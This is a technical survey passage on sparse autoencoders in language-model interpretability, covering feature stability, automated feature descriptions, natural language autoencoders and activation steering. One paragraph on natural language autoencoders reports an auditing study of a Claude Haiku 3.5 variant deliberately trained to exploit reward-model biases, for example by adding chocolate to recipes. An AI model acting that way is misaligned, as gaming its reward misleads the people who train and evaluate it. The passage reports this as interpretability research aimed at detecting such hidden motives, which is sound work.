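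Even across nine training runs with different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. At least some of these unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it predicted very well which texts would activate it. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments of longer, often foreign words. Each run therefore probably misses some features that a person would find easy to understand.

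Larger dictionaries overlapped less, as did those with more active features per token, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, so TopK's more accurate reconstructions may come with less repeatable features. Earlier studies that found over 90% agreement had used smaller ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between features from different layers of that collection is weaker evidence than it appears.

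The features that activated most often tended to reappear under every seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs across models, layers, sizes and designs. They found that stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, while unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms.

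They also found that groups of unstable features can cover the same small region of the space from one seed to the next, even when no single feature recurs. Suppose a model uses a plane for something continuous, such as the circle of weekdays. Three features 120 degrees apart, like the arrows in the baseball, anger and French triangle, can rebuild every point of that plane, and so can the same three turned by 60 degrees. The closest arrows in the two sets have a similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count none of the features as shared, even though each set describes the whole plane. Part of the seed dependence is therefore a difference in where the axes are drawn. Researchers have proposed penalising large weights to make the choice of axes more repeatable, but a repeatable choice could still be arbitrary.

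### No complete list and no smallest parts

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, challenged the idea that SAE features form a canonical set of units. Such a set would be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members have no smaller parts. To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Some of the added features replaced ones the smaller SAE already had, but others improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed.

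To test whether features are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an ordinary one. Chanin and colleagues recount that earlier work with this method broke an "Einstein" feature down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This suggests that some features are not atomic, but a meta-SAE will also return a list of parts for a direction that has none. Einstein could have his own direction that happens to lie near the directions of things associated with him. This evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence on completeness.

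The reconstruction error also has structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of the error, which should not be possible if the error were random noise. A missing feature would have this effect. If the dictionary has no direction for Korean, every Korean text leaves an error along the missing direction, in proportion to how strongly Korean is present, and a linear function can predict that error. The other half needs a different explanation, and a larger dictionary might not remove it.

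The 10% of computing power that Gao and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 was not unusually low. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) put the usual figure for the best SAEs of the time at less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, with an SAE at only one layer. Bushnaq suggested that people overlook this because they don't realize that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0. An SAE could capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth of them, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

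### SAEs on untrained networks

SAEs may find readable features even in a language model that has not been trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies of them with random weights. An automated procedure wrote an explanation of each feature and scored how well it predicted the feature's activity. The scores were similar for the trained and random models.

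An SAE can find readable features even in a random network because text itself combines a few elements at a time from a large stock. The token "baseball" enters the network as its own embedding vector, and the random layers transform it in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a baseball feature in a network that cannot predict text. This weakens any inference from "a person can name this feature" to "the model uses this feature", including the one often drawn from the blind ratings of Bricken and colleagues. It does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless. Successful interventions, such as steering, are better evidence that a model uses a feature, because strengthening the baseball feature in the random network would not produce an article about baseball.

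### Detecting a concept that already has labels

If SAE features were the model's own units, we would expect them to make good detectors. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this, in which classifiers had to recognise harmful intent in messages to a chatbot, including kinds of message that were absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the activation vectors did very well. Classifiers built on SAE features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds of message, though SAEs trained for chat data closed about half the gap. Google DeepMind gave basic SAE research a lower priority after this test.

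The faults already described would produce this result. A probe can use the whole activation vector, while a classifier on features can use only what the SAE encoded, and absorption stops some of those features from activating on inputs where they should. The DeepMind team still found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing flaws in data sets, such as accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

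One reply to this and similar results is that they test the wrong use of SAEs. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are good at finding concepts nobody had listed, and that acting on a concept one can already define is a different task. The reply is fair for detection, since a researcher with labelled examples of harmful intent doesn't need a method whose main advantage is working without labels. But steering towards a requested concept is also acting on a known one, so accepting the reply considerably weakens the case for steering with SAEs.

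### The case for atomic features

By 2026, the evidence mostly favored the modest reading. The strongest recent argument against it is the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues, which holds that a true inventory of features would itself produce the variation between SAEs. Suppose the model has a fixed list of atomic features that is too long for any dictionary we can train. Under their recovery principle, an SAE with m features will then learn the most common atoms in its training text, and a larger SAE will learn the same atoms plus less common ones.

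Their guarantee covers every atom i for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of texts in which atom i is active, T(m) is the sum of those shares over all atoms after the m most common, and C is a constant. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of m, so quadrupling the dictionary size doubles that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the proof guarantees. The proof assumes that the SAE may use about as many active features as the model does, and that each atom in any pair sometimes occurs without the other.

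Peng and colleagues illustrate the pressure towards atoms with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the pair, "sidewalktree", would save space in a small vocabulary. But to describe a tree on its own, the speaker would have to combine it with a second word, "nosidewalk". Both vocabularies then contain two words, and the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" allow shorter descriptions.

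The theory yields three predictions. Peng and colleagues tested them with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on 90 million texts.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many features of a small SAE recur in every larger one | Match the directions of a 4,096-feature SAE with those of five larger SAEs | About 70% had a match in all five |
| SAEs trained on different text share features | Compare 16,384-feature SAEs trained on five selections of text, such as only Wikipedia-based data or none | 26 to 59% matched |
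| Large enough SAEs contain both broad and narrow features | Look for known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species | Average recovery at every level was best at 65,536 or 131,072 features |

For comparison, they ran the second test on principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Its directions depended heavily on the text. At most 15% of them matched when the text changed, and the median was 1%.

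The third prediction implies that splitting and absorption should reverse as dictionaries grow. In one case, the 512-feature SAE's feature for inputs beginning with "a" activated on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab". At 2,048 features it activated on only 24% of them, and a new "ab" feature activated on 87%. In still larger dictionaries, the "a" feature recovered. Peng and colleagues describe the intermediate features as "molecules", combinations of atoms that often occur together. In the 4,096-feature SAE, a single feature responded both to mathematical transforms and to questions about the *Transformers* franchise, while the largest SAE had separate features for these.

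The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest, 128 instead of 32. This suggests that much of the splitting comes from forcing too much sparsity. Chanin and colleagues also found more absorption in sparser SAEs, but they found more in wider ones too, and concluded that adjusting size and sparsity was unlikely to solve the problem. Both results could be right if Chanin and colleagues' SAEs, with 16,000 and 65,000 features, were still on the downward part of the curve. Nobody has yet shown that the curve rises again for the model they studied.

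The persistent features are also consistent with Paulo and Belrose. The 70% figure comes from comparing only decoder directions in a small dictionary, which should contain mostly common atoms. The 30% figure comes from a dictionary of 131,000 features, most of which are rare. A theory of common atoms predicts much more agreement in the small dictionary than in the large one.

Two limits seem more serious. First, the tests used embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. These models don't generate text, so there is no output to steer, and activations inside a model that predicts the next token may behave differently. Second, the features could persist because of the text rather than the model. If baseball is common in every collection of English, SAEs may keep finding it even if the model has no atom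 for it, and the results for untrained networks strengthen this concern. The theory gives a good reason to expect stable features for common concepts, but its case for a complete inventory depends on atoms that no SAE has yet reached.

### Neurons as a dictionary that needs no training

In late 2026, Cammarata's Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the premise that neurons are too mixed in meaning to interpret. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B looked at neuron poles, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In Cammarata's view, much of what looks like an arbitrary mixture grew from an earlier meaning. For example, one neuron came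 to detect "iy" during training, then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and on how many weak activations are included.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the measurements behind part of this view. The paper studies a Qwen model with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons based on experiments. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though the use of random text makes this a fairly easy test. In a harder test, with the neuron switched off, substituting activations simulated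 from its description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines what a neuron adds as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when it activates for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it activates for the Gospel of John, so it can look polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. Across the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could still add different things on different occasions.

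The replies have concentrated on how far this generalises. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%, when the count includes a block that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results are based on, and would like to see tests on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. An explanation would be most useful in those cases, but is probably also most likely to fail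 there.

If the neuron results hold up, the argument for training SAEs on MLP neurons becomes much weaker. This doesn't apply to the residual stream, which has no special axes to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the kind of compression that superposition describes in the residual stream, but not in the MLPs.

Even in the residual stream, however, MLP neurons could serve as an alternative to SAEs. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, and each neuron writes along its own fixed direction. Together they form a dictionary of 458,752 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, which is larger than most SAE dictionaries. This dictionary needs no labels or second training run, and it doesn't change with a seed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that such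 directions steer about as well as trained methods.

An SAE would still give a shorter description. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons per token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers, whereas an SAE from Gemma Scope 2 describes a layer with 10 to 150 active features, though with a larger error. The SAE's features would then summarize what the neurons compute, and researchers could check a doubtful feature by looking at which neurons write along its direction.

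## How features get their names

Training gives each feature a number but no name. To steer text towards baseball, someone first has to find out which of perhaps 16,000 features stands for baseball, if any does. A person can read the passages that activate a few hundred features, but some dictionaries have millions, so researchers now leave most of the reading to language models.

### From example texts to a description

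In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, based on texts that activated them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version of this method for SAEs. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a language model and recorded where each feature was active. They then asked a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write a short description of each feature from 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. They put the cost at $200 for a million features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still calls much the same pipeline typical.

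A fluent description can be wrong, so the pipeline also tests it on other passages. In the test called detection, a language model sees the description and a mixed set of passages, and marks those on which it expects the feature to be active. The score is its accuracy:

detection score = (activating passages marked + other passages left unmarked) / all passages

Suppose the description is "text about baseball" and the test uses 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. If the model marks 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, the score is (90 + 90) / 200 = 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

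A description that scores 0.9 can still be far too broad, because the test uses equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the feature. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of text. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, a feature at that rate would be active on 100. If the model still misjudged 10% of each group, it would mark 90 of those 100 passages and 9,990 others, so fewer than 1% of the marked passages would activate the feature.

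Paulo and colleagues compared detection with several other scores. The costs below are for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each. The last column gives each score's correlation with people's ratings of how well the descriptions fitted the passages.

| Score | What the scoring model does | Cost | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks the passages on which it expects the feature to be active | $588 | 0.59 |
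| Fuzzing | Judges whether the highlighted tokens fit the description | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | Ranks passages by their similarity to the description | $50 | 0.32 |

For an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, the median description scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Descriptions assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both, and descriptions of an untrained SAE's features scored about 0.55. The typical description is informative but leaves a good deal unexplained. The untrained SAE's low scores are consistent with the finding that SAEs learn readable features even in random language models, because the SAEs in that work were trained and only the language models were not.

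The choice of passages also affects how well a description scores. For one feature, the strongest activations all came from passages about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. A description based on those alone scored 0.74 on detection. When the passages came from the whole range of activations, the description also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.54. The strongest passages were plainly about food and leftovers, but the wider sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles.

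### Reading off the tokens a feature promotes

A second approach looks at what a feature writes. A decoder direction d lies in the same space as the residual stream, so we can skip the remaining layers and multiply it directly by the matrix W_U that turns the final residual stream into token scores:

w = W_U d

The logit lens computes w = W_U d, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score equal to the dot product of its row in W_U with the feature's direction d. Suppose a two-dimensional toy model has d = (0.6, 0.8) and the rows (2, 1) for "baseball", (1, 2) for "inning" and (1, −1) for "the". The scores are 2.0, 2.2 and −0.2, so the direction promotes "inning" and "baseball" and slightly suppresses "the".

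The method needs only one matrix multiplication and no text, but it leaves out whatever the skipped layers would have done with the direction. It should therefore work best near the end of the model, and Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found that it does. They first applied the model's final normalization step to the direction, then gave the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to GPT-4o mini, which wrote a description.

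A second method includes the effect of the later layers. It runs the model on 32 short random prompts, fixes the feature at a high activation, and averages how much each token's score changes. GPT-4o mini then describes the feature from the tokens whose scores changed most. Both methods are output-centred because they describe how strengthening a feature changes the model's predictions.

To compare these descriptions with the usual kind, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two tests:

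- For the input test, another language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average, however small the difference.
- For the output test, the researchers generated text while strengthening the feature, and did the same for two random features. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

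Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and output-centred descriptions did better on the output test, often by large margins. Combining all the evidence generally gave the best results on both. The difference between the tests makes sense because an SAE feature has separate encoder and decoder directions, and training doesn't force them to represent the same concept.

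One feature activated mainly on text about business and competition, but strengthening it promoted words about war. A reader could infer "trade war" and "bidding war" from the two descriptions together, but not from either alone. In a sample of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the two kinds of description were similar for 41 features. For 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 the output-centred description was more general, and for 13 they had no clear relation. The sample excluded features with a failed description, so agreement across all features is probably lower.

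Output-centred descriptions can also cover features that have no known activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from the tokens these features promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in residual-stream SAEs, but only 9% of those in MLP SAEs. Many features listed as dead are therefore just rarely active. However, most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and a single token, unlike ordinary text, so it is unclear how often these features matter in practice.

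### How names mislead

A name based on activating texts can correctly describe the tokens a feature is active on but miss the context. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its description begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a scoring model that sees "is" highlighted can tell that it fits. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because it doesn't distinguish the sentences that activate the feature from the many others that contain such a verb.

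Detection can miss the same fault when the token is rarer. If a feature is active on "pitch" only in baseball reports, the description "the word 'pitch'" will still score well, because few randomly chosen passages contain the word in any sense. A fairer test would include passages about sales pitches and musical pitch. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking such passages from those that activate features with similar decoder directions.

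Abstract concepts are hard for both approaches. A 32-token passage can be enough to recognize a mention of baseball, but it may be too short to recognize a circular argument or an unreliable narrator. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to give poor descriptions of features that depend on longer contexts. The logit lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, and there may be no word for some features, such as one that represents a position in the text.

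A name may describe when a feature is active but not what it does, which is the fault that matters most for steering. One feature scored only 0.6 on detection because the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern, yet strengthening it makes the model write words about reputation. To catch such cases, Paulo and colleagues measured how much more probability a scoring model assigned to a description when given steered text instead of ordinary text. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure than features with high ones. Arad and colleagues later gave features separate input and output scores and found that features rarely score high on both.

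In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined whether a feature's name still fits when the steering strength changes. They asked small Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models 20 introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as how to make soup. They selected the features that were most active when a model answered in its characteristic introspective vocabulary, and named each feature from the responses that activated it most. They then steered with one feature, three features at once, and random directions, each at a range of positive and negative strengths. Each combination of direction and strength is one cell of the grid. Researchers who check a name by steering usually test a single feature at a single strength, which is only one cell.

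One Qwen feature got the name "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases such as "as an AI". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Steering at a strength of −500 lowered this to 72.9%, as one would expect from the name. Steering at +500 would be expected to add disclaimers, but the share fell to 34.4%, and the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. Both strengths are large, since the activation vectors at this layer have an average length of about 1,600. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, so part of the effect may be the model breaking down.

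The result on Gemma is cleaner because the text remained about as varied as normal, whereas the result that contradicted its feature's name came from damaged text. Weakening a feature with a similar name in Gemma reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of responses, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The name is incomplete, since a reader could use it to predict the drop in disclaimers but not the shift to "we".

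The study also found effects that one could not predict from any single feature's name. Subtracting any one of three Qwen features, named for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder, left recipes intact at −500. Subtracting all three at once produced a recipe's layout filled with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 responses. The same thing happened in 6 of 2,400 responses for random directions that distorted the activations about as much, and in none of 360 for other sets of three features.

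It is not known how often names fail in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further clear case, but Qwen's text was already repetitive at the steering strengths that changed its style. They also named the features using responses from their own study, and passages from a broad collection of text might have produced better names. For now, it seems sensible to use automatic descriptions only as a cross-check, as the 2026 paper *Beyond the Black Box* does with those from Neuronpedia.

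### Where labels come back in

SAE training uses no labels, but a user who wants to steer towards baseball starts from a concept and has to find the matching feature. Searching the automatic descriptions for "baseball" requires no labelled examples. The result depends on the passages, prompt and language model used to generate those descriptions, and on the user's judgement if the search returns several candidates or none. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, relies on automatic descriptions in this way.

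Other methods explicitly reintroduce labels. Jørgensen and Hansen match features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found their features by sorting responses into groups, which amounts to labelling the responses. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) lists recent selection methods that use task performance, supervision or similarities between features. Checking feature names can also take expertise. For a trial of *DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failed descriptions, the developers recruited three people with research experience in interpretability and still gave them a 30-minute tutorial.

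Choosing a feature may take fewer labelled examples than supervised steering does, perhaps only a few. Picking one feature out of 16,384 takes only 14 bits of information, while computing a direction from examples means estimating thousands of numbers. However, anyone who has labelled examples of a topic such as baseball can compute a direction from them immediately, without an SAE.

### Descriptions without a dictionary

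In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that needs neither a dictionary nor a separate naming step. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the language model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, takes in one activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. As with an SAE, the loss is the squared error:

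L = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses text in place of the SAE's list of feature activations. Its verbalizer describes an activation vector in words, and its reconstructor rebuilds the vector from that description. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the reconstruction error and makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. On three Claude models, NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in activation vectors rescaled to length 1.

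NLAs rely on some supervision. Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude to say what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. Training on these summaries gave the descriptions a readable style, but probably also some of Claude's assumptions about how language models work.

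An NLA's main advantage is that it can express ideas that have no entry in a dictionary. In one test, an AI agent had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA found this motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and better naming could not have fixed that. However, the comparison somewhat favors the NLA because it started as a copy of the altered model and so already contained the relevant knowledge, while the SAE learned only from activations on generic text.

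The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93% of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. For a sentence that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, an NLA produced the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Yet a model given only an NLA's description could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

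These results are compatible because a description can identify a vector without being true. A description with wrong names may still let the reconstructor recover that the text is about someone's real name. This is the central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). SAEs have a similar problem, because a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features match the model's own concepts. The judge checked claims against the text, not the activation, so the false-claim rate could include accurate claims about what the model predicts will come next.

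Studies disagree on whether more training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. They propose a different training objective that limits the increase. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens instead of relying on single claims, because recurring claims are more often true.

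NLAs also require a lot of computation. The main stage of training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, and an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation vector it describes. Researchers have to check these descriptions one by one. An SAE takes much less computation to run, and its features keep the same meaning, or the same faulty name, from text to text, so researchers can count how often a feature occurs and test its name on thousands of passages.

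To steer text, a user can edit an NLA's description, turn both versions back into vectors and add the difference to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". When they changed the description to refer to a mouse, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes in garbled sentences. This lets a user describe a change in plain words, even one for which no SAE has a feature. An SAE feature, however, has a fixed direction, which researchers can test at many strengths and reuse on any text.

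## Changing a feature's activation to steer the text

Steering with an SAE feature changes the activation vector along the feature's decoder direction by an amount that depends on a chosen strength. Researchers define this strength in several ways and use "clamp" for edits that behave quite differently from one another.

### Adding and clamping

The simplest edit adds a multiple of the decoder direction d to the activation vector x:

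x′ = x + αd

Here d has length 1 and α is the steering strength. A negative α moves the vector away from the concept. This edit doesn't use the encoder, so it adds the same amount at every token, whether or not the feature is already active.

Clamping, the method that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, sets the feature's activation to a chosen value instead. Jørgensen and Hansen write out the steps:

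1. Encode x, and let z be the feature's activation.
2. Decode to get the reconstruction x̂, and keep the error e = x − x̂.
3. Replace z with α, leave all other activations as they were, and decode again.
4. Add e to the result and pass it to the next layer.

The decoder adds up directions in proportion to their activations, so replacing z with α changes its output by exactly (α − z)d. Since x̂ + e = x, the edited vector is

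x′ = x̂ + (α − z)d + e = x + (α − z)d

Clamping therefore adds a multiple of d that depends on the input. If a feature has activation 2 on some token and the user clamps it to 20, the edit adds 18d. Where the feature is off, the edit adds 20d, and where its activation is already 25, the edit subtracts 5d.

That last case is awkward for a user who wanted more of the concept everywhere. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) avoids clamping for this reason and uses addition instead. For removing a concept, though, it is useful that clamping's effect depends on the input. Clamping to 0 subtracts zd, the amount the SAE detected, and doesn't change tokens where the feature is off. Adding −20d would push every token away from baseball, including unrelated ones.

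Some researchers leave out the fourth step. Arad and colleagues add to the feature's activation and pass on only what the decoder returns, which gives

x′ = x − e + αd

Even at α = 0, this edit replaces x with its SAE reconstruction. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance, so the same edit on their model could discard up to 35% of the variance. If steering this way makes the text worse, some of the damage may come from dropping the reconstruction error rather than from changing the feature. Running the model at α = 0 with the SAE in place would measure that part of the damage.

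*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a replication of Anthropic's experiments, uses "clamp" to mean multiplying a feature's activation. A coefficient c changes the activation from z to z + cz, so the edit adds czd. By this formula, the edit can't turn on a feature that is off. With a coffee feature, a coefficient of 2 changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from alcoholic drinks to coffee, and a coefficient of −2 changed a continuation about coffee to one about a generic health product.

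| Edit | Change to x | If z = 2 | If z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with α = 20 | αd | 20d | 20d |
| Clamping to α = 20, error kept | (α − z)d | 18d | 20d |
| Addition with α = 20, error discarded | αd − e | 20d − e | 20d − e |
| Multiplication with c = 9 | czd | 18d | 0 |

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Templeton and colleagues used SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. An SAE on an early layer may mostly find features for particular words, and an edit near the end of the model leaves few layers to incorporate the concept into a sentence.

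A single layer may also hold only part of a concept. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that some features steered reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The researchers suspect that the model builds some concepts over several layers. In that case, an SAE at a middle layer captures only part of the concept, and later layers add the rest as they would have without the edit. One can also edit several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses 16 features from 16 different layers of Llama 3.1 8B, adding each chosen feature at its own layer with a fixed strength between 0.34 and 1.12.

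Steering methods also differ in which tokens they edit. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the feature on every token, including the special beginning-of-text token. The work on side effects edits only the last token of the prompt, which is enough to measure how the next-token probabilities change. For longer text, editing every token has a much larger effect, because attention carries the change from earlier tokens to later ones.

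The model's output becomes part of its input, so once it has written "baseball", the baseball feature may become active even without steering. Addition still puts the full α on top of that activation, while clamping adds only the difference between the activation and its target value. Addition could therefore be more likely to steer too strongly in a long answer.

### Units for the strength

A steering strength has to be judged against the length of the model's activation vectors. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average lengths of about 1,577 in their Qwen model, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama, at the layers they steered. A strength of 10 is nearly 30% of the average length in Llama but less than 1% in Qwen, so they tested strengths up to 1,000 in Qwen, 400 in Gemma and 10 in Llama.

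The average length can be misleading even within one model. The Qwen average was measured on prompt tokens, but the vectors for generated tokens were only about 840 long. A strength of 1,000 was therefore about 63% of the typical length for prompt tokens and 119% for generated tokens.

Another common unit of steering strength is the feature's maximum activation over a large collection of text. Templeton and colleagues mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times this maximum. They usually had to go beyond the range seen in ordinary text to get interesting results, perhaps because they were raising one feature alone when several related features would normally be active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model wrote nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

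Arad and colleagues instead multiply a steering factor s by the largest activation of any feature on the prompt. If that activation is 50, a factor of 2 adds 100. This adapts the strength to the model and layer, but the same factor can add different amounts on different prompts.

In all of these units, the best strength varies by feature. Jørgensen and Hansen try 20 strengths, from 100 to 575, and choose the best for each feature. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) defines a feature's steerability as the smallest strength that produces a fixed improvement in the intended behavior. Features whose decoder directions have many close neighbors in the dictionary need less strength. The paper's explanation is that steering is never perfectly targeted. If a neighboring direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with d, adding 10d also adds 7 along the neighbor, and neighbors with related meanings help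 produce the behavior. The same overlap probably makes the steering less specific.

### From no effect to repetition

Arad and colleagues show how the output usually changes as steering strength increases, using a feature for "hair" from layer 22 of Gemma 2 and the prompt "She saw a". At a low strength, the model writes about a woman in black clothes in the distance, just as it does when an unrelated feature is steered at a low strength. At the best strength, it writes about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". At a high strength, it writes "hair" over and over.

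A layer 8 feature for "primary" has no useful range between too weak and too strong. At a medium strength, the model writes about a teacher, which the researchers count as no steering effect. At a high strength, it mostly repeats "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to signal to later layers which word the model has just read, and strengthening it makes them predict what usually follows that word. A user could have ruled the feature out by its very low output score, which measures how much a feature promotes its own tokens.

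A simplified calculation shows why the useful range can be narrow. Suppose "hair" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at some point in the text, and each unit of strength raises its score by 1 relative to every other token. The formula that turns scores into probabilities multiplies the odds of "hair" by e for every such unit:

| Strength | Probability of "hair" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.2% |
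| 6 | 4% |
| 9 | 45% |
| 12 | 94% |

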